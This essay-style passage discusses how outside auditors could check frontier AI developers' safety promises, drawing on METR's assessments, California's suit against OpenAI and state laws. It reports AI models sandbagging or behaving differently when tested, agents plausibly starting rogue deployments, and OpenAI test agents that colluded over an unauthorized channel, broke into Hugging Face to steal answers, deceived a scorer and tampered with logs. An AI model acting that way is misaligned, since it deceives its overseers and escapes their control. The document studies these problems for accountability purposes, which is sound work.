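One objection is that auditors have no mature standards to apply. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, acknowledges in its report on third-party assessments that no technical standards exist for testing frontier models' capabilities, which makes different assessors' results hard to compare. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. There is also no settled method for measuring whether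 a model would try to undermine human control.

This is a strong objection to any auditor who certifies that a model is safe. It is much weaker against the biology promise, because dated records can settle whether a review took place. An audit report should therefore separate findings about whether a model is safe from findings about whether a review took place.

For the harder questions, Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Companies could then learn from one another's methods, and scientists outside the industry could help write standards. Readers could also tell careful evaluators from lenient ones, which is hard when an evaluator publishes only a verdict.

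### Agreeing on scope and access

Next, the auditor and the developer agree in writing on what the auditor may see. For the biology promise, the auditor needs the test results, the signed reviews, the logs of who could use each model and when, and private interviews with the reviewers. The agreement should also settle who may redact the report and what happens if the developer refuses a request.

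It should state the purpose of the work too, because companies use outsiders for quite different things. The Frontier Model Forum describes three functions:

- **Confirmation:** outsiders check the developer's own tests, by repeating them, reviewing their design or following the reasoning from the results to the decision.
- **Robustness:** outsiders apply methods of their own, which can include trying to break the safeguards.
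- **Supplementation:** outsiders supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example by designing a specialized biology test.

Supplementation can improve a developer's tests, but it isn't an independent check of them. A company that announces "third-party assessment" could mean any of the three. The Forum also expects developers to decide when to bring in outsiders and how deep the work should go, an arrangement better suited to advising companies than to giving the public proof.

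Brundage and colleagues propose a much wider scope, in which auditors would examine the whole organization, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a correct finding about one part can lead to a wrong conclusion about the rest. For example, a developer might review every public release perfectly while thousands of its employees use a model that nobody has reviewed.

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment that METR ran in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any of the four could have withdrawn without public notice at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. This probably helped persuade them to take part. But a company that expected a bad result could have kept itself out of the report, so a binding audit shouldn't offer the same option.

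### Gathering the evidence

The auditor begins by compiling a complete list of deployments. In the invented case, the developer lists 12 releases, but its access logs show that people outside the training teams used 15 models. The three missing from the list were internal deployments. The developer may have left them out innocently, but an auditor who relied on its list would not have looked for their reviews.

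The auditor then compares the date of each signed review with the time the first user gained access. Eleven of the 12 public releases had a timely review, and the other's was dated two days after release. One of the three internal models had a timely review, and the other two had none. The developer therefore kept its promise for 12 of 15 deployments (80%). The developer's own list would have given a figure of 11 of 12 (92%).

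Interviews can reveal problems that don't appear in the paperwork. For example, a reviewer who signed off on time might say that the 400 pages of results arrived at six the evening before a nine a.m. launch, which left too little time to read them. The auditor should talk to reviewers without their managers present, ask several of them the same questions, and check the answers against emails and file histories.

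The auditor also repeats some of the tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Suppose the framework requires stronger safeguards for a model that answers 60% of 200 biology questions correctly. The developer reported 57% for one model, and the auditor's repeat gives 61%. With only 200 questions, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so neither score shows which side of the threshold the model is on. Reducing the margin to three points would take roughly 1,050 questions. The auditor should report that the test was too small to support the decision, but needn't accuse the developer of cheating.

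Repeating a test gives a fair comparison only if the auditor has nearly the same model version, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. It also can't show whether the questions measure the right thing. A model may know a lot of microbiology without being able to help anyone make a weapon, or it may do badly on textbook questions and still be useful to someone in a laboratory. A biologist needs to examine the test's design to judge whether it measures the right thing.

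An auditor of internal models needs to know how employees and other AI systems use them. The four companies in METR's pilot gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but it didn't think the agents could have made them hard to shut down. METR couldn't have reached either conclusion by testing public products from outside the companies.

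### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. It might refuse a dangerous request in a test but accept the same request from a customer, or it might deliberately do badly so that its developers underestimate its abilities. In the biology example, a careful reviewer could approve a score of 57% for a model capable of 80%, which would make the review useless even though the developer had kept its promise.

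Auditors can look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming on tests. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to read the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be doing so, and exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading.

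The checklist depends on honest answers from the company, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its behaviour. Auditors can add other checks, such as comparing test results with records of real use, or briefly training a copy of the model to do its best on the task. If the copy's score rises from 57% to 80%, the original score understated what the model can do. None of these checks can prove that a model has no hidden ability, and hidden abilities will probably become harder to rule out as models get better at recognising tests. Auditors should therefore treat a reassuring test result as one piece of evidence and ask which safeguards would still work if it were wrong.

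### Judging the claim and recording the gaps

The developer clearly broke its biology promise in three of 15 cases, two of which involved models that nobody had reviewed. Before finishing the report, the auditor lets the developer correct factual errors. If the developer can show that one of the internal models ran for only ten minutes, the auditor can call that breach minor but should still count it.

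For other claims, auditors need to judge the evidence separately from the conclusion, because a company can be right for bad reasons. In May 2026 METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A pass-or-fail verdict would have hidden this weakness, and Anthropic might have used the same survey for a more dangerous model.

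The auditor must also record what it asked for and didn't get. For example, the developer might withhold the wording of the biology questions and all the records of a foreign subsidiary. The auditor can check whether the reviews happened on time without the questions, but the subsidiary may have deployed more models. The finding should be that the developer broke its promise in at least three of 15 known deployments, and that the auditor couldn't check the subsidiary. In its updated review of the February report, METR explains that it similarly tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on non-public evidence.

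### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits of the same promise can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to show readers this difference. The table applies the levels to the invented promise.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Example for the biology promise | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely the company's own information, mainly about a particular system | Check the reviews for the 12 releases on the developer's list | Yes; the best of current practice |
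| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less on the company's statements; covers risks across the company | Find all 15 deployments in the access logs and interview reviewers | A near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a wider range of the company's systems and processes | Compare the access logs with separate records of computing use | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Establish that nobody forged the logs or hid a deployment | Not yet |

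An AAL-1 auditor could have honestly reported that the developer reviewed 11 of 12 releases on time, without the auditor ever learning about the internal models. An audit's level doesn't measure how safe the company is, so a careless company could undergo an AAL-2 audit and get a terrible report.

Higher levels take longer because the auditor has to check things that a lower-level auditor would accept on trust. When METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in 2026, it relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores and a questionnaire supplied by the company, and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. METR's later work on the pace of research at Anthropic took more than eleven weeks.

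Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI because companies and evaluators already know how to do it. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach AAL-2 soon, since an outsider who depends heavily on a company's statements can't say much about risks elsewhere in the organization. For AAL-3 and AAL-4, they propose research and early trials but not yet a requirement, because the necessary technology and organizations don't exist.

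This order is sensible, but both recommended levels assume some honesty from the company, and a company with something serious to hide is the most likely to abuse that assumption. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its review practices at the time wouldn't have withstood a developer that tried to game them. Until higher levels are feasible, whistleblowers and unannounced checks will have to help detect dishonesty.

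### Findings that go out of date

Developers release models much more often than once a year. In September 2026, METR published evaluations of two new Claude models three weeks apart, so an annual audit that ended in August would have covered neither. More thorough reviews can take longer. METR published its review of how Anthropic had assessed the models it had on 15 July on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date.

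Brundage and colleagues propose choosing the type of review by how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would conduct periodic in-depth assessments of matters that change slowly, such as who may approve a release. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated checks would continuously monitor the parts that change most often. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

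For the biology promise, the auditor might state that the findings apply only while the developer uses the same tests and approval system. If the developer replaced the tests in March, customers would know not to rely on last year's report. The auditor could also ask for an automatic alert whenever someone gains access to a model that has no signed review. Such an alert would have caught the two internal models on the first day, at little cost.

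Last year's audit should not be treated as evidence about this month's model, but annual audits are still useful because an approval system may stay the same through ten releases. If the auditor finds that managers can bypass it, all ten releases are in doubt.

### Protecting secrets

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Details of a biological test could help someone make a weapon, and a description of a training method could help a competitor. Auditors already have several ways to work with such material:

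- **On-site review:** the auditor reads files in a secure room or on the company's computers and leaves without copies.
- **Small circles:** only two or three members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, under a strict confidentiality agreement.
- **Filtered access:** software, possibly an AI system, analyses the files and gives the auditor only a summary.
- **Redaction:** the auditor writes a full report and the company removes secrets from the public version.

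Auditors also have to protect what they learn, because each auditor that holds a company's secrets gives thieves another target. METR, which described its rules in February 2026, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models in March and had probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but considered both incidents near-misses.

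Each protection makes the audit less credible. A ban on copying, which Illinois will allow, makes the auditor's findings hard for anyone else to check. If the auditor uses the company's computers, the company may be able to see which files the auditor opened. An AI summary could leave out crucial information, especially if the audited company made the AI.

Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. The company could seal a copy of everything the auditor read and give the auditor a hash of the files, so that a second auditor could later examine the same evidence and confirm that nobody had altered it. The auditor should also see the full text before deciding whether a redaction is fair. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report on sabotage risks, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Brundage and colleagues suggest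 giving full reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, even when the public gets only a summary.

### METR at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 most clearly shows what inside access can achieve and how redaction can limit it. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve twice as fast has half as much time to test each new level of ability.

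Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. During this period Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

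METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence was Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

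METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. METR considered this estimate substantially uncertain, but was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which would have helped readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

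The reason is plausible, and it also has a safety argument behind it, since helping competitors go faster could increase the risk METR was studying. But readers who rely only on the published analysis can't rule out that progress has barely accelerated, because the lowest estimate was 1.1. To believe that the pace has probably doubled, they have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

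METR's agreement did at least allow it to tell readers that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and whether important findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. It would be simpler to give a regulator the legal right to read the unredacted report.

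Anthropic also limited the scope halfway through by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on this, so the public knows only that the check didn't happen. A company that has promised to put substantial resources into safety would normally want an outsider to confirm that it has done so.

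### What the August risk report left out

METR also reviewed Anthropic's public statements on the same subject. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR could read, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up did exceed a factor of two.

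METR used the private figures to calculate the acceleration implied by one of Anthropic's main indicators, and got a factor of 1.97. That is below 2, but the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, and most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean something clearly lower. METR found that the public report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

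METR found this problem by comparing the public wording with the private evidence. An outsider with only the public report couldn't have found it, and neither could an auditor who only checked whether each sentence was true. Any audit of a company's public statements should include the same comparison.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority to hold Anthropic to account. Some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR shares an office building with some of them. During the assessment, one team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the person's work.

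The November findings are evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, because METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on an important point. Gyges's criticism about authority is stronger. Anthropic could cancel part of the investigation and withhold most of the best evidence, and METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. In its pilot with four companies, METR had also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Even an unpaid evaluator has to be careful about what it disputes if it needs a company's permission to investigate, and most auditors will also depend on the company for their fee.

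### The break-in at Hugging Face

Investigations of serious incidents start differently, because investigators already know that something went wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the agents did this to steal the test's solutions.

Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the agents had done. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorized message board. They found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system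 to accept it.

Stealing the answers and deceiving the scoring system call for different remedies. Better protection for the answers would help against theft, but might do little about agents that try to pass off a cheat as a real solution.

Readers can check more of this investigation than of the later one at Anthropic. The report's opening statement, reposted by beSpacific (2026), says that apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Cotra, another of the investigators, thinks a careful reader can interpret the published evidence about as well as the team can. However, the team didn't publish its prompts or code.

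The investigation still had narrow limits. OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on that period. Six days is also very little time to reconstruct the behaviour of 1,200 agents. METR has called for companies to keep systematic logs of such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings. Investigators should also be able to extend the period if the evidence points to relevant events before or after it.

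The agents had even tried to tamper with logs, which is a problem for ordinary audits too. In the biology example, the auditor found three missing deployments by trusting the developer's access logs over its list of releases. If AI agents can alter such logs, an auditor needs a copy the agents can't reach. METR argued in October that companies should protect their tools for observing AI as carefully as their most important security systems. During 2026 its researchers had found weaknesses in the internal monitoring of AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI.

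## Reporting the findings and attaching consequences

In the hypothetical audit, the developer completed biology reviews on time for 12 of 15 known deployments, and the auditor couldn't examine a foreign subsidiary. The auditor has to tell readers how serious these gaps are, and somebody has to give the developer a reason to fix them.

### The auditor's opinion

Financial auditors normally give one of four standard opinions, which auditors of AI companies could borrow.

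| Opinion | What it means | When it might fit the biology audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The auditor has enough evidence and found no material problem | All 15 models had timely reviews |
| Qualified | The claim holds except for a stated problem or gap | The developer missed three reviews but kept the rest of its framework |
| Adverse | The problems are so serious or widespread that the claim is wrong | Managers routinely released models without reviews |
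| Disclaimer | The auditor couldn't get enough evidence to form an opinion | The developer withheld its access logs |

The choice between an adverse and a qualified opinion depends on the claim. If the developer claimed only that every model had a timely review, the opinion should be adverse, because the claim is false. If its framework contained twenty promises and it kept the other nineteen, a qualified opinion on the whole framework might be fair. The developer would prefer the qualified opinion, so it and the auditor should agree on the claim to be audited before fieldwork begins. The auditor also has to qualify the opinion because of the subsidiary, or disclaim an opinion if the subsidiary may have deployed a large share of the models.

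A deviation is material if it could change what a sensible reader decides, such as whether a hospital buys the model or a regulator investigates the company. Financial auditors often start from a percentage threshold, such as 5% of pre-tax profit, but a similar rule would work badly for safety. A developer that reviewed 199 of 200 models on time missed only 0.5% of its reviews, but that failure is material if the unreviewed model was the first one able to help somebody make a biological weapon.

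When deciding whether a failure is material, the auditor should consider what the model could do, how many people could use it, and whether the failure could happen again. Running an unreviewed internal model for ten minutes might be immaterial on its own. It would be material if a manager had bypassed the approval system to start the model, since the manager could do the same with the next one.

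A deviation can be material even if it causes no harm. The biologist who reviewed one public release two days late may have found nothing wrong with it, but the developer didn't know that when it released the model.

### Who reads the report, and what records support it

Illinois will let developers redact both the state's and the public copies of the audit report. It would be better to send the full text to the board and the regulator at the same time and let the developer redact only the public copy.

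The law firm Cooley warns companies that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps certain communications between lawyers and clients confidential. A company might ask its lawyers to hire the auditor and then argue that the report is privileged. Legislators could prevent this by stating that privilege doesn't cover legally required audit reports. They could still protect the private legal advice a company gets on how to respond to a report.

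An audit also depends on what the company wrote down months earlier. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. In the biology example, a manager might claim in November that a reviewer had approved the March release by phone. By then everyone knows that the model caused no harm, so people may sincerely remember being more confident than they were.

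A record made on the day of a release decision can settle later disputes about it. The record should identify the model version, the test results available, the person who approved the release and anyone who objected. Depositing a hash of each day's records with an outside party would reveal any later changes without disclosing the contents.

### From correction plans to insurance

A bad report can lead to several consequences, which suit different failures.

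| Consequence | Works best when | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correction plan | The company can fix the problem and an outsider checks the repair | The company may keep promising repairs |
| Fine | The breach is clear | A large company may treat it as a business cost |
| Withdrawal from the market | The product is dangerous now | Customers lose a service, and internal use may continue |
| Liability for false statements | The company made a specific claim | Companies may promise less |
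| Negligence suit | An identifiable person suffered harm | It comes after the harm, and the cause may be hard to prove |
| Procurement ban | The government is a large customer | Officials may use it against a company they dislike |
| Insurance terms | An insurer can estimate the risk | The company may go uninsured |

The developer in the biology audit should first stop using the two unreviewed internal models until a biologist has examined them. It could then change its software so that nobody can give users access to a model without a signed review. The auditor might return after 60 days and try to get around the new control. If the control failed, a fine would be easier to justify than after the first report.

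Liability for false statements makes it riskier for a company to make public claims. If the developer had advertised that a biologist reviews every model before use, the audit would show that this was untrue. If managers had seen the access logs, it could also show that they knew. But cautious lawyers may replace the claim with "we take biological risks seriously", which nobody can disprove. A legal duty to publish specific commitments limits how vague a company can be.

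To win a negligence suit, an injured person generally has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, acted carelessly and caused the injury as a result. What the company knew can be crucial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit by a woman who says she reported a dangerous user to OpenAI. According to her, the company called the report "extremely serious and troubling" but didn't restrict the account. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

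Safety promises may themselves support such a suit. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of negligent undertaking, under which someone who takes on a protective task and performs it carelessly can be liable for the resulting harm. A plaintiff might argue that a developer took on such a task when it published its safety framework. The plaintiff would still have to show that the broken promise caused an injury, so nobody could sue for negligence over the missed biology reviews if no one was hurt.

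Insurers can raise premiums before anyone is hurt. Suppose an insurer covers losses of $500 million, and a bad audit leads it to raise its estimate of the annual chance of such a loss from 1% to 2%. Its expected cost rises from $5 million to $10 million a year, so it would want at least $5 million more in annual premiums, which exceeds Illinois's maximum penalty for a single violation. However, insurers have little history to estimate these chances from, and they may refuse to cover the worst risks.

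### When a penalty is large enough

A company that cares only about money will comply if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the authorities catch and penalize a violation, F is the penalty, and G is the company's gain from not complying.

Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in its securities filing of 2 November 2026, or about $185 million a day and $128,000 a minute. The table shows how long a company with that revenue takes to bring in the amount of each penalty. The last column gives the largest gain from a violation that the penalty outweighs if the authorities catch one violation in four.

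| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time to earn it | Largest gain it outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | $250,000 |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes | $750,000 |
| California marking act, one day | $5,000 | 2 seconds | $1,250 |
| California marking act, one year | $1.825 million | 14 minutes | About $456,000 |
| EU marking duty, 3% of annual turnover | About $2 billion | 11 days | About $510 million |

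The California marking penalties are included only to compare scale, since Anthropic doesn't generate realistic images. The EU figure assumes four quarters at $17 billion. A fine based on the previous year's turnover would be much smaller because the company is growing so quickly.

Suppose skipping a biology review lets the company release a model a week early, raising that week's revenue by 1%, or about $13 million. Illinois's maximum penalty of $3 million wouldn't outweigh this gain even if the state caught every violation. If it caught only one in four, the penalty would have to exceed $52 million. If authorities imposed a maximum fine of 3% of turnover in full, it would be large enough even if they caught only one violation in a hundred.

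They often wouldn't. For example, FPF's *California's SB 53* explains that the law's penalties depend on the severity of the violation. But repeated violations can raise the total. If an Illinois court counted the three missed biology reviews separately, the maximum penalty would be $7 million ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others), which is still only 55 minutes of revenue.

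The calculation also leaves out damage to a company's reputation, which may matter more than the fine. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists lost goodwill among the risks of breaking SB 53. If a damaging report reduced the company's revenue by 0.5% for one quarter, the company would lose $85 million, about 28 times Illinois's maximum fine. The risk to reputation deters a company only if customers would learn of the finding and care about it, so excessive redaction weakens the deterrent as well as the public's understanding. Lawsuits could add far more to the company's losses, especially after a disaster.

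Managers may not bear the cost of a penalty that the company pays years later, and a bonus for an early release could matter more to them. Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users also seeks to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. Personal liability could deter a manager whom a company fine wouldn't, but it might also lead managers to avoid written records.

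Audits can make modest penalties more effective by raising the chance of detection. In the $13 million example, the penalty must exceed $260 million if the chance of detection is 5%. If an audit raised that chance to 50%, a penalty above $26 million would be enough. Illinois's audit requirement may therefore deter more violations than its fines would alone, but the maximum fine is still too low to deter violations that save a large developer even a few million dollars.

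### The legal protection dropped from SB 813

Companies might also seek audits voluntarily if a good result protected them in court. California's SB 813 originally offered this protection. According to CalMatters, the attorney general would have designated private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and applications and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met their requirements.

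If someone then sued over personal injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had exercised reasonable care, provided the model was certified when the injury occurred. The plaintiff could rebut this presumption by proving that the developer had been careless. Plaintiffs normally have to prove carelessness anyway, but the certificate would have given the developer an initial advantage. The certificate would probably have helped less against strict product liability, which the Lines complaint also claims, because a company can be strictly liable for a defective product even if it was careful.

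There is a good case for such a presumption. Developers would know before an accident what precautions a court was likely to accept, and specialists, rather than a jury that already knew how badly things had turned out, would judge those precautions. The presumption would also create demand for auditors. For example, a developer that expected to lose $40 million a year in lawsuits, and could halve that by being certified, would have good reason to pay $5 million for an audit.

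A developer would pay for the cheapest certificate that gave the same legal protection. If one certifier demanded $10 million in additional safeguards and another demanded none, the developer would have a strong reason to choose the second. An audit that had made nobody safer would then make it harder for injured people to win their cases. The state could have refused to redesignate a lenient certifier, but only if officials noticed the leniency.

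A certificate can also cover less than a court assumes. An auditor who tested for biological risks may know nothing about whether the same model encourages a stalker. A narrower safe harbour would apply only to the risks and model version the auditor examined, and a company that withheld evidence would lose it. Honest developers would keep most of the benefit.

Legislators instead removed the presumption. Later versions of the bill first had a new commission designate verification organizations, then an existing state agency. The law of 9 September 2026 contains no such protection. Omitting it avoids the danger of a certificate that is too easy to get, but leaves developers with much less reason to seek a demanding one.

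### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts can punish careless conduct even where no law requires an audit. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers or interferes with the public. Bonta is effectively asking the court to decide how carefully a developer must test dangerous models, though the complaint doesn't rely on negligence or SB 53.

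Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring while failing to follow its internal policies. His office adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

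The second allegation may be easier to prove, because a court can compare OpenAI's public assurances with its records. To decide whether the testing was a public nuisance, the court would have to judge how much danger is acceptable in developing AI, with few precedents to guide it.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Giving up profits isn't a sufficient deterrent by itself. If a company gains $13 million from each violation and the authorities catch one in four, it still keeps an average of $9.75 million per violation. To make violations unprofitable, the court would have to impose a further penalty of more than $39 million for each one caught.

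OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri also cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and its stronger safeguards. OpenAI deserves credit for these steps, and the outside investigation revealed a good deal. But the reports and stronger safeguards came after the attack, so they don't show whether OpenAI's earlier precautions and assurances were adequate.

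The case also shows how hard it is to investigate without a right to audit. The state served a subpoena in late September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that's true, the state knew less about some of OpenAI's incidents than an auditor with good access would have.

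As of early December 2026, no ruling had been reported, and OpenAI hadn't been found liable. Four nonprofit organizations have separately sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, not damages. If either case succeeds, the public could get some of the protection of a safety law, but only after lengthy litigation and perhaps with different rules for each company.

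### SB 53's first year in force

California said the hack involving OpenAI didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). No fine or lawsuit under SB 53 had been publicly reported by early December.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks while letting the government check companies' claims. The absence of fines therefore doesn't by itself show that the law has failed. But the law didn't require OpenAI to report one of the year's most informative incidents, which is a failure even when judged by that purpose. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

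Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass an outsider's security and compromise confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it might miss an attack on the developer's own systems. Bonta says OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access in one such attack. Developers should have to report these attacks too, because they can reveal the same loss of control before an outsider is harmed.

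### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal evidence that a company has kept from its auditor. In the biology audit, an engineer might know of a sixteenth model running on a server whose logs the auditor never received, and even a careful audit of the other 15 would not uncover that model.

SB 53 prohibits retaliation against protected employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final text protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only maintains servers might not qualify, even though they are the person most likely to notice a hidden deployment. California's general whistleblower law may still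 help an employee who reports illegal conduct.

Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that whistleblowers can sue under SB 53 but can obtain only injunctions and attorneys' fees. If a developer fires an engineer who earns $400,000 a year for whistleblowing, and a court orders it to rehire the engineer a year later, the engineer still loses $400,000 in pay unless another law provides compensation.

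An audit law should protect anyone, including contractors, who gives the auditor relevant information, and compensate them for lost pay. It should also override confidentiality agreements that would stop them from sharing that information. The auditor still has to verify what people report, because they may be mistaken or see only part of the system. In this case, the auditor could check the server's computing records before adding a sixteenth deployment to the report.

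## Checking whether an audit law works: New York hiring tools and European platforms

Illinois won't require safety audits until 2028, so nobody can yet measure how well they work. But New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023, and the EU's largest online platforms have published three rounds of compulsory audits. Researchers and officials have examined both laws, and many of the problems they found could also affect audits of AI developers.

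### What New York requires

Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The main measure of bias is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate, 0.4, divided by the men's, 0.5, which gives 0.8. US regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with the law, though it may have broken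 others.

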